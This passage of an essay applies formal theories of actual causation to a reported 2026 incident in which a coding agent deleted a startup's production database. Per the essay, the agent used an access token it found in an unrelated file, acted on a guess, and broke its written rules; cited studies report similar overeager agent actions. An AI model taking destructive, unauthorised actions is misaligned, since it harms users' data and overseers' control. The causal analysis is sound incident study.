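# Finding the causes of a single AI agent action: actual causation, from formal definitions to incident reports

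## One deleted database and the question of its cause

Actual causation, or token causation, is the relation between a particular event and whatever brought it about. A court that asks who caused a certain fire is asking about actual causation, and so is an engineer who asks why a certain server went down on a certain night. "Smoking causes cancer" is a different sort of claim because it concerns kinds of events. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how to tell the causes of a single event from its surrounding circumstances, and in recent decades computer scientists have offered mathematical definitions. The question has recently begun to arise for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending requests to other software. Occasionally one of those actions does harm that somebody has to explain.

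### The incident

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Production is the live system that customers depend on, while staging is a separate environment for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

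Most of what the public knows about the run comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, who had lost his data and was angry about it. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove that it is authorized. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to the task and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.

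Railway's own statement, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request, the token on the user's machine and the immediate deletion. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about the token's authority. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab replies that this token had account scope, the widest of several, and that a suitable narrower scope existed, though he concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation partly supports him, since a project token works in only one environment of one project. But if Crane's domains belonged to the production service, as seems likely, he would have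 needed a token for production anyway. Crane also complains that Railway does not limit tokens by operation, which seems to be correct. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none.

Nobody disputes that the API lacked a confirmation step. Abdelwahab writes that a volume deletion in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

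What happened to the backups is less clear. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so both were deleted together. Railway's *Backups* page does warn that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

The written rules come from the agent's answer when Crane asked why it had acted, the "confession" of his title. The agent quoted two rules, never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane says the quotations agree with Cursor's published system prompt and with his own project rules. By its own account, the agent broke the first rule outright by guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. It may have broken only the spirit of the second, because git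 is a program for tracking versions of code, and a request to a cloud provider's API is not a git command. Crane reads the git rule as a ban on destructive acts in general.

Press reports differ from Crane's account of the agent's instructions. *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, in The Zambian Observer, describes the task itself as fixing the credential mismatch. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. The Zambian Observer lists Crane's post among its sources, so its version may just be a loose paraphrase. The difference would matter if it were real, because an agent told to fix the mismatch was acting closer to its instructions than one that came across it by chance. Crane's post reproduces the delete request and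 the agent's later answer, but not his own request to the agent or the full sequence of steps in between.

The accounts also differ on the recovery. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. By 27 April he had announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reprints. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data. But Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported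 that significant gaps remained. These two reports are probably out of date, because they closely follow Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard, and gave this incident as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups, and promises that it will revisit how customers choose a token's scope. The documentation still includes the warning about wiped volumes, and Railway tells users of its Postgres databases that backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself.

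### Candidates for the cause

Investigators have to specify an effect before they can name its cause. In this case, a volume was deleted, and PocketOS and its customers then went through a weekend without their recent bookings. Three months' records were not permanently lost, since both parties say PocketOS got its data back. The deletion and the weekend without bookings may have different causes. If the backups had been somewhere safer, the agent would still have deleted the volume, so the backup design is not a candidate cause of the deletion, though it is a strong candidate for the weekend without bookings.

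With that proviso, the candidates are these.

| Candidate | On 24 April | Imagined alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch | Present in staging | The credentials match |
| User's request | A routine task | The request rules out any deletion |
| Written rules | One forbids guessing, another destructive git commands | A rule forbids every deletion that the user has not asked for |
| Model's decision | Delete the volume | Ask Crane first |
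| Model's training | Yielded a model that acted on a guess | Yields a model that checks first |
| Place of the token | In a file open to the agent | Out of the agent's reach |
| Token's authority | The whole account | Domains only |
| API | Deletes at once | Waits or asks for confirmation |
| Backups (lost weekend only) | Gone or out of sight | Within the customer's reach |

The people involved each singled out one or two rows of the table. Crane called the incident a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design, and left the question of the model for a later post. Cooper told ABC News about a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, focused on the founder's own choices, and found it harsh but "not entirely wrong" to call the incident entirely his fault, as a viral remark had. These accounts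 need not conflict, because several rows can be causes of the same deletion. Much of the disagreement may be about blame, which is a separate question from causation.

### This deletion, and deletions in general

"What caused it?" is easy to confuse with "What makes agents do such things?" The second question is about type causes, the conditions that tend to produce a given kind of event, and researchers answer it by comparing many runs.

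There have been many similar incidents. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a production database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *SNARE* (2026), a study of 10,000 runs that deliberately elicits such conduct, cites Crane's post as one of several production incidents. It calls the conduct "overeager", meaning that the agent completes a harmless request but also does things that nobody authorised.

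Controlled comparisons have identified some conditions that affect agents' behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) removed a declaration of consent from the prompt and left the rest of each scenario unchanged. Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (p = 0.00024). *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) is closer to the PocketOS case because it recorded whether coding agents would use an access token they happened to find. One agent, OpenCode, got such a token through to a mock service in all five runs without a file of written rules, and in none of the runs with the file. This result is exploratory and based on very few runs.

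Neither finding settles what happened on 24 April. Crane says his agent had written rules and used a token it found anyway. The lack of a rules file can make such acts more frequent across many runs, but it did not cause this one if the agent had rules.

Risky conditions do not always lead to harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off the approval of individual commands on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents issued DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table, against production systems. A review found that both targets were scratch tables that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild, and the team lost no production data. The paper presents this as an anonymised illustration and makes no claim about how common it is. These agents had production access without approvals,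 as in the PocketOS run, but no damage followed. A list of dangerous conditions therefore cannot by itself identify what caused the deletion in the PocketOS run. Identifying the cause requires asking how that same run would have gone if one thing about it had been different.

### The parts of an agent run

An agent run is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, decisions, tool calls and tool results, from the task to the outcome. The decisions come from the model, a trained network that reads everything so far and produces the next piece of text or the next action. Its input includes the user request, which states the task, and the system prompt, which contains instructions that the product's maker and often the customer write in advance. Tools are the operations the model can use, such as running a command in a terminal, and a tool result is what comes back, such as an error message.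 Permissions determine what a tool call can accomplish. A prompt can only influence what the model decides, whereas if an access token has no authority over a volume, no tool call using that token can delete it.

A step is one decision together with the tool result that follows it. At PocketOS, the mismatch presumably reached the model as a tool result, the search for a token took one or more steps, and the last step was the request that deleted the database. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for finding the step at which a run went wrong. Shah warns that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step at which the agent decided on it. If the agent decided on the deletion before it looked for a token, the decision came earlier than the delete request.

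### Equations, interventions and the but-for test

A structural causal model makes "if one thing had been different" precise. It consists of a set of variables, with an equation for each that says how its value depends on the others, or that its value comes from outside the model. Shah treats a whole agent run as such a model. For the deletion, three variables are enough to begin with, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

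- T: a token with authority over the production volume lies in a file that the agent can read.
- D: the agent sends the delete request.
- V: the volume disappears.

The equations are T = 1, D = T and V = D × T. The first represents how PocketOS had stored the token. The second means that the agent sends the request if and only if it has such a token. The third means that the deletion depends on both the request and the token, because Railway's API would refuse a request without a valid token. Solving the equations in order gives T = 1, D = 1 and V = 1, which is what happened.

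An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are.

| Intervention | T | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set D to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set T to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set T to 0 and D to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows how an intervention differs from an observation. An engineer who accepted these equations and read in a log that no request had gone out would infer that the agent had found no token. If she blocks the request herself, she can't draw that conclusion. The token is still in its file, so T stays at 1. Intervening on a variable can change only that variable and those downstream of it.

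Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the model, this means that setting the event's variable to some other value changes the outcome. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Joseph Halpern, whose definitions of causation use models of this kind, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law, the law of compensation for harm. The request passes the test because setting D to 0 makes V equal 0. The token passes for the same reason. So both Crane, who complains about the token, and Cooper, who complains about the agent, can point to a real cause.

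A missing safeguard can also count as a cause, once the model has a variable for it. Let C be 1 if the API holds every deletion for 48 hours and 0 if it doesn't, so that the last equation becomes V = D × T × (1 − C). On 24 April C was 0. Setting it to 1 keeps the volume in place, so the missing delay was a cause too. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing harm done by groups of agents, also represents omissions this way, with a variable for each required intervention that nobody issued, such as a halt. Railway's change of 1 May in effect set C to 1 for every later request.

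All these verdicts depend on the model, as Halpern stresses, and could change in a different one. The variable T combines two facts, that someone left the token in a file and that the token had such wide authority, so the model above cannot separate PocketOS's part from Railway's. The equation D = T also implies that the agent would have stopped without this token. Neither Crane nor Railway offers evidence for that, and the agent might have kept looking.

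Suppose a second token with the same authority was stored in another file. Without the first token, the agent would have used the second, so the first fails the but-for test even though the agent used it to delete the volume. This is called preemption. Now suppose instead that two agents sent valid delete requests at the same instant. Either request alone would have deleted the volume, so neither passes the test, and neither seems to have caused the deletion. This is called overdetermination.

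## The Halpern–Pearl definition, applied to the deletion

In 2001, Halpern and his fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause to handle preemption and overdetermination. It keeps the but-for test but allows an investigator to hold other parts of the situation fixed while applying it. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The last version, which he calls the modified definition, is the simplest of the three. Below, "the Halpern–Pearl definition" without a date refers to the 2015 version.

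### AC1, AC2 and AC3

The definition applies to a structural causal model in a particular context. The context is the values of the variables determined outside the model, such as whether the data centre has power. Halpern calls these variables exogenous and all the others endogenous. Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects.

Let X be a variable, or a set of variables, with the actual value x, and let φ be the outcome. According to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

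- **AC1.** X = x and φ both occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and some other value x′ for X, such that φ does not occur if X takes the value x′ while every variable in W keeps its actual value.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2 alone.

AC2 requires that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ. This means that φ is false in model M and context u after an intervention sets X to x′ and W to its actual values w\*.

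AC1 excludes things that never happened. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Halpern points out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition. Its set W is called the witness here, though Halpern also uses the word to include the values w\* and x′. When the witness is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. Halpern proves that this holds for all three versions of the definition.

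Freezing some variables while leaving others free isolates one path from cause to effect. Halpern and Pass (2025) justify this in *Causality Without Causal Models* with the example of a loan decision. Suppose an applicant's gender affects the decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find gender's effect through salary alone, one can hold the perceived reliability at its actual value and vary gender.

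### What the earlier versions allowed

In the 2001 and 2005 versions, the witness variables could also take values that they did not have in reality. With two agents sending requests at once, one could test the first request while imagining that the second agent had stayed idle. This would make too many things count as causes, so both versions add a sufficiency condition. When X has its actual value and the witness variables take their imagined values, φ must still occur, whichever of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. The 2005 version is stricter because it also requires φ to occur when only some of the witness variables take their imagined values. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008), an online copy of the 2005 article, sets out this version in full.

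An example from Hopkins and Pearl prompted the stricter rule. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. A's loading should not count as a cause of the death, but the 2001 version counts it as one, because the death would depend on A's loading if B shot and C did not. Under the 2005 version, A's loading is not a cause because it is not sufficient for the death. If only C's shot is removed and B still does not shoot, the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun. The 2015 version needs no sufficiency condition, because a witness that keeps its actual values satisfies it automatically. It also excludes A's loading, because holding variables at their actual values cannot make the death depend on A.

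The versions also disagree about safeguards that were never triggered. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the victim survives. A similar case for an agent is an API that demands confirmation for every deletion but never receives a delete request. Under the two earlier definitions, the confirmation step is a cause of the volume's survival, because they allow us to suppose that a request was sent. Under the modified definition it isn't, because other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values, and no request was sent. The confirmation step and the absence of a request are a cause only together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. The modified definition seems to give the better verdict for anyone who wants to claim credit for a safeguard, though Halpern admits that intuitions about the antidote may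 differ.

Halpern also proves that whatever is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so the modified definition is the strictest. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, so he shows only that the modified definition is useful.

### The test on each variable

The first model of the deletion combined the token's place and its authority in one variable. A better model separates the authority and adds the backups. It takes the delete request as given and leaves open why the agent sent it:

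- D: the agent sends the delete request (actual value 1).
- A: the token in the request has authority over the production volume (1).
- C: the API blocks the deletion until a person confirms it (0).
- B: the recent backups are on the same volume as the data (1).
- V: the volume disappears (1).
- L: PocketOS is left without its recent data (1).

The context fixes D, A, C and B. The equations for the other two variables are V = D × A × (1 − C) and L = V × B. The value of B follows Crane's account, which Railway disputes in part. L stands for the lost weekend rather than lost data, because the data was recovered.

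| Change | V | L | Cause of the deletion? | Cause of the lost weekend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| D to 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A to 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| C to 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B to 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| V to 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Yes |

Every variable is a cause of the lost weekend, with an empty witness. The backups are not a cause of the deletion under any witness, because B does not appear in the equation for V. The pair "request sent and token had authority" satisfies AC1 and AC2 but fails AC3, because either half alone satisfies the first two conditions.

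Halpern's corresponding example is a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. All three versions of the definition count both the lightning and the match as causes. In models like this, where the outcome needs every condition at once, the definition adds nothing to the but-for test. It also doesn't rank the causes, so it does not help anyone choose between Crane's complaint about the token and Cooper's about the agent.

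The verdicts also depend on how specifically one describes the outcome. Halpern and Pearl discuss a case in which heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning then burns the forest in June. The rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire at all. Similarly, suppose somebody had moved the agent's task from 23 to 24 April and the agent would have deleted the volume on either day. Moving the task would be a cause of there being a deletion on 24 April, but not of there being a deletion at all.

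Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, actual causation is not transitive. An investigator therefore can't show that an early step in a long agent run caused the final outcome just by tracing a chain of causes between them, and has to test each early step against the outcome itself. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives an example in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy blocks the rock. Her throw caused the block and the block kept the window intact, but her throw did not keep the window intact. Similarly, a delete request that triggers a filter causes the filter to act, and the filter's action saves the volume, but the request does not save the volume.

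### If the agent could answer the prompt

The equation V = D × A × (1 − C) assumes that the confirmation step would have stopped the deletion. That holds if only a person can confirm and the person refuses. But some confirmation steps only send another message to the program that made the request. The following example is hypothetical, since the PocketOS incident involved no confirmation step and nobody knows how the agent would have responded to one.

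Suppose the agent would have confirmed the deletion whenever the API prompted it to. Adding the prompt would then not have prevented the deletion, so the missing prompt is no longer a but-for cause. Whether it is still an actual cause depends on how the modeller represents the agent's behaviour in the causal model.

She can leave the agent's answer out of the model. The equation then becomes V = D × A. The prompt no longer affects anything in the model, so its absence is not a cause under any version of the definition.

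Or she can give the answer its own variable, Y, with the equation Y = D × C: the agent confirms if it has sent a request and the API prompts for confirmation. The volume disappears if the agent sends the request, the token has authority, and either no prompt appears or the agent answers it. No prompt appeared in the actual incident, so Y was 0. AC2 allows her to freeze Y at 0 and set C to 1. The prompt then appears, the agent doesn't answer, and the volume survives. The missing prompt is therefore an actual cause after all, with Y as its witness.

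| Assumption about the prompt | Missing prompt a but-for cause? | An actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person can answer, and refuses | Yes | Yes |
| The agent always confirms; its answer has no variable | No | No |
| The agent always confirms; its answer is the variable Y | No | Yes, with Y frozen at 0 |

The last verdict is hard to accept, because in the witness the agent ignores the prompt, whereas under the model's equations it would confirm. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. An assassin poisons the coffee only because a bodyguard has put in an antidote, and all three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. He grants that this seems unreasonable and avoids it by discounting witnesses that are too abnormal, which adds a requirement to the three conditions.

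### Omissions and the background

The missing confirmation is an omission, and the modeller tests its variable like any other. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a doctor who forgets to treat a patient on Monday. The lack of treatment is a cause of the patient still being sick on Tuesday.

The definition can count too many omissions as causes. If the hospital has 100 doctors and the model has a variable for each, the other 99 doctors' failures to treat the patient are causes too. Likewise, if the model had a variable for every employee of PocketOS, Cursor or Railway who could have revoked the token in time, each employee's failure to do so would be a cause. Halpern and Pearl give the modeller two ways to prevent this. She can leave such variables out, so that the other doctors' inaction belongs to the context, or she can include them and declare certain combinations of values not allowable,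 so that the test ignores them. Their example is a houseplant that went unwatered, although Billy had promised to water it. It is easy to defend a model that excludes the possibility of Vladimir Putin watering the plant, but harder to defend one that excludes the possibility of the owner's sister doing so, since she had a key and came by to check on things.

By that standard, the missing confirmation step is a strong candidate for inclusion. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, so an API deletion that somebody could stop is a realistic alternative.

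Anything the modeller treats as background cannot be a cause under the definition. In Halpern and Pearl's example, most models of a forest fire leave out oxygen, but an analyst of fires on Mount Everest might include it. In the deletion model, the agent's training and its reasons for sending the request are background, so they are absent from the list of causes regardless of their importance.

### The cost of finding causes

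Checking one but-for cause requires solving the equations once for each alternative value. A full search under AC2 takes much more computation, because any subset of the other variables could be the witness. In the model above, testing one candidate cause of the lost weekend involves four other variables, so there are 16 possible witnesses. With 40 other variables, there would be about 1.1 trillion.

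Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete. A proposed witness can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one in reasonable time in every case. When the candidate is a set of variables, AC3 also requires showing that no smaller part of the set would do, which puts the problem in a somewhat harder class, D₁ᴾ. The earlier definitions are harder still in general, because each proposed witness must also pass the sufficiency condition for every relevant subset of variables. These are worst-case results, and small models like the one above are easy to handle. But Halpern notes in *Actual Causality* that applications in computer science tend to involve hundreds of variables.

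Exact solvers exist, but according to Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), they work only for models whose variables are all yes-or-no and whose equations are fully known. A language model meets neither condition, because its next action can be almost any text and no short equation describes its decisions. Their paper, *Searching for Actual Causes*, gives three approximate algorithms that run in polynomial time. The basic one is a beam search, which tries interventions, keeps the most promising ones, and extends those in the next round, using the minimality condition to limit the search. The second uses the structure of the causal graph, when available, to split the problem into smaller ones. The third is for models with random elements and uses its samples to test the interventions whose effect is still uncertain.

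The basic algorithm needs the variables, their possible values, an oracle and a heuristic, but not the equations. The oracle, which can be a simulator or an experiment on a real system, determines whether the outcome still occurs under a given intervention. The heuristic estimates how close an intervention comes to preventing the outcome, and Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design one for each kind of problem. In their tests on an existing yes-or-no system, extended versions of it and small random models, the basic algorithm approximated the full set of causes, and the other two algorithms usually improved on it. The heuristic looks like the main obstacle for agent runs, because a run either deletes the volume or doesn't, and it is not obvious what would count as coming close to not deleting it.

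Another way to reduce the computation is to restrict the models. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, apply the three definitions to fault trees, diagrams that engineers in aerospace and nuclear power use to work out how a system can fail. A fault tree combines basic failures through AND gates and OR gates up to the failure of the whole system. A minimal cut set is a set of basic failures that together bring the system down, when no smaller subset of them would. They show that when exactly the failures in one minimal cut set have occurred, each of them is an actual cause. They also show that, under the 2005 and 2015 definitions, deciding what caused a failure is easier in fault trees than in general models.

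The deletion model fits this format if "no confirmation step" counts as a basic failure. The lost weekend then has a single minimal cut set, made up of the request, the token's authority, the missing confirmation and the placing of the backups. All four are causes, as in the table. The agent that answers its own prompts does not fit, because standard fault trees contain no negation, so repairing one failure can never bring about another. With this agent, adding the missing confirmation step lets the agent confirm the deletion itself. An engineer who drew the incident as an ordinary fault tree would probably treat that confirmation as an independent event that did not happen, and so overestimate the protection the prompt provides. This limitation is serious because agents often react to obstacles.

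### The objection that the modeller decides

Three models of one prompt gave two different verdicts. Halpern and Pearl anticipated the complaint that a modeller can get whatever answer she wants. They call the dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the dispute to which model represents the world better, and they add that people argue about this in court. In his survey, Halpern gives the example of a traffic accident that an engineer blames on the road design, a mechanic on the brakes, a sociologist on the pub near the highway and a psychologist on the driver's depression. He considers all four answers reasonable, since each expert treats different things as background.

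Rosenberg and Glymour, reviewing Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, call the modified definition clean and unambiguous but conclude that it fails as a general tool. In their main counterexample, a gang leader orders an obedient henchman to join him in a murder. Both shoot at the same time, and either shot would have killed the victim. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. If the leader had not shot, neither would the henchman, and the victim would have lived, so the leader is a cause. If the henchman alone had not shot, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim, and freezing other variables does not change that. The two shots together fail AC3, because the leader's shot is enough. So under the definition, the henchman is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable. They report that Halpern, in a personal communication, endorsed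 the verdict for the abstract causal structure, with letters in place of the gang members, but they do not report his view of the murder case.

They concede that the verdict is right for machines. If one faulty component forces another to fail, a mechanic should replace the first. An agent system can be viewed both ways. Suppose a lead agent sends a delete request and orders a subagent, which always obeys, to send the same one. An engineer repairing the system would find it useful to learn that the lead agent is the cause. But a definition on which the subagent's request was not even part of a cause would not help an inquiry into whether the subagent should have refused.

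A modeller can change the model here too. In a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started alone, Halpern adds variables for whether the fire came about through the match only, the lightning only, or both. He then holds the two "only" variables at 0, and the lightning and the match each become a cause in their own right. Adding the corresponding variables to the murder example makes the henchman a cause. Halpern defends such changes by arguing that a modeller who includes the mechanism evidently cares about it. That is a fair reply, but it also lets someone who already wants to blame the henchman choose a model in which he is a cause.

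The force of the objection depends on what the competing models disagree about. Hitchcock gives two basic requirements for a causal model: it must yield what actually happened, and it must imply only true statements about what would have happened otherwise. If the prompt stops the agent in one model and the agent confirms it in another, the second requirement rules out at least one of them, and an experiment could in principle decide between them. But the two models of the agent that always confirms agree on everything the agent would do. They differ only in whether they include a variable for its answer, yet the missing prompt is an actual cause in only one of them. No further evidence about the agent would settle that disagreement, so an investigator who names the missing prompt as an actual cause should state which model she used.

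Halpern conceded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that causality must involve more than the structural equations. He proposed also ranking situations by how normal they are, which would rule out the strange witness in which the agent ignores its prompt. Rosenberg and Glymour consider his successive versions of this remedy ad hoc, and think it would be "a very bad thing" if the theory guided courts.

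Halpern and Pass's paper of November 2025 gives a version of the definition that does not need structural equations. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is another true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. A must again be minimal, and C corresponds to the witness. This version works in any framework that gives counterfactuals a meaning. When the statements are limited to combinations of variables with their values, it coincides with the modified definition.

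The framework allows two things that the older definition excludes. First, causes and effects can be more complex statements, including "one or the other" and statements about beliefs. That might suit the PocketOS agent's own explanation, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, if one is willing to speak of a model's beliefs. Second, the framework can allow backtracking, which is reasoning from a change in one event to what came before it. Someone who supposes that no delete request went out might then conclude that the agent had found no token, a conclusion that an intervention on the request rules out. The modeller still has discretion, since she now has to choose the language from which A, B and C come and supply the account of what would have happened otherwise.

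## Backup causes and several sufficient causes

In the deletion model, every condition had to hold for the volume to be deleted, so the but-for test found all the causes. The test fails when something else would have deleted the volume anyway. This is likely to happen often with agents, because an agent that meets an error can try another way, and several agents or instructions can lead to the same act.

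The four cases below are hypothetical and don't use the earlier variable definitions. D now equals 1 if the volume disappears. "The original definition" is the 2001 version of Halpern–Pearl. Unlike the modified version, it allows witness variables to take values they did not actually have. The NESS test, from legal theory, counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome.

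| Case | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API request, with the command line as a fallback | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Two agents' requests, A's arriving before B's | Neither | A's only | A's only | A's only |
| User's request and injected instruction | Neither | Each | Only the pair; each is part of a cause | Each |

The remaining case, in which one instruction outranks another, has a table of its own because the verdicts depend on the model.

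### A fallback that never ran

Suppose the agent deletes the volume through the API, and would have used a command-line tool if the API request had failed. Let R be 1 if the request goes through and C be 1 if the agent uses the command line. The equations are:

- R = 1
- C = not R
- D = R or C

The actual values are R = 1, C = 0 and D = 1. Setting R to 0 makes C equal 1, and the volume is still deleted. The request therefore fails the but-for test, although it deleted the volume.

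Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, an investigator can freeze C at 0, its actual value. Setting R to 0 then gives D = 0, so the request is an actual cause, with C as its witness. As Hitchcock explains for a parallel case, freezing the backup leaves only the direct route open. The request is also a cause under the original definition, because C keeps its actual value. It passes the NESS test too, because it was enough by itself to delete the volume and the other actual condition, an unused command line, was not.

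In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to handle backups without freezing anything. On his account, one event causes another if a chain of but-for causes links them. Hitchcock illustrates this with Suzy, who breaks a window with a rock, and Billy, who would have thrown his if she hadn't. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, the window would have survived, because Billy would already have held back. The breaking depends on the rock's flight and the flight depends on the throw, which completes the chain. An agent's fallback is harder for Lewis's account, because an agent normally waits for the tool result. If the request got lost on the way, the agent would see the error and use the command line instead. The deletion therefore doesn't depend on the request's arrival, so the chain breaks, though freezing the fallback still works.

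Freezing also matters in methods built for larger models. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets no loan. If she were a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had good credit, she would still have been rejected as a woman, so the but-for test counts neither her gender nor her credit as a cause. If we hold fixed that she failed no credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, but changing her credit does not. Instead of searching for one witness, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many sampled witnesses to give each candidate cause a score. This score ranks Alice's gender above her credit, whereas the same score without witnesses ranks her credit higher. The scores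 agreed with the definition of actual causation in all ten checks on an artificial model that included preemption and overdetermination, though sampling can miss a rare witness.

Counting the API request as a cause seems obviously right, but the same equations also describe the agent that would always have answered its own confirmation prompt, if R means that no prompt appears and C means that the agent answers one. In that case the missing prompt also counts as a cause, which is hard to accept. Halpern proposed normality in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* because of such pairs, which have the same equations but different intuitive answers. It is not clear that normality separates these two cases. Both witnesses are normal if normality means proper behaviour, since an agent should give up after a failed deletion and should not confirm its own deletions, and both are abnormal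 if it means what this agent usually does. An investigator who accepts the request as a cause but rejects the missing prompt needs some other reason, perhaps that the request was an act and the missing prompt an omission.

### Two requests, one of which arrives first

Now suppose that agents A and B each send a delete request for the same volume, and A's arrives first. B's request finds nothing left to delete. Let A and B be 1 if the respective agent sends its request, and let HA and HB be 1 if that agent's request is the one that deletes the volume:

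- D = HA or HB
- HA = A
- HB = B and not HA

| Change | HA | HB | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A to 0, with HB frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither request passes the but-for test. Under the modified definition, A's request is a cause, with HB as its witness. B's request is not a cause, because A's request still deletes the volume when B is 0, no matter which other variables are frozen at their actual values.

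The original definition gives the same result but takes more steps. It allows an investigator to suppose that A sent nothing, in which case the deletion depends on B's request. But the sufficiency condition requires that the volume still be deleted when B's request is sent and HB is reset to its actual value of 0. The volume isn't deleted in that case, so B's request is not a cause. Under the NESS test, A's request was sufficient for HA = 1, which was sufficient for the deletion. B's request is not part of any such chain because HB was 0.

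Philosophers call this late preemption, because the backup process was still under way when the outcome occurred. The case of the unused command line is early preemption, because the successful API request kept the backup from starting.

The variables HA and HB are essential because a model without them, D = A or B, is symmetric between the agents, so no definition could use it to tell them apart. Everything that simpler model implies about the two requests would still be true. The agents differ in whose request arrived first. An investigator would have to find that in the cloud provider's log, because the agents could have sent their requests in a different order. Halpern notes that the equations need not fix the order of arrival in advance. The context can determine which request arrives first, or each variable can be indexed by time, and the analysis stays essentially the same.

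*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) defines causes by removing steps from a recorded history, such as a log. Roughly, the test removes an opening stretch of the history, drops any later steps that have become impossible, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. The test works for the case of the unused command line, which never entered the log and so cannot replace the API request. It does not single out A's request here, because removing A's request lets B's go through.

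### Two instructions, each sufficient
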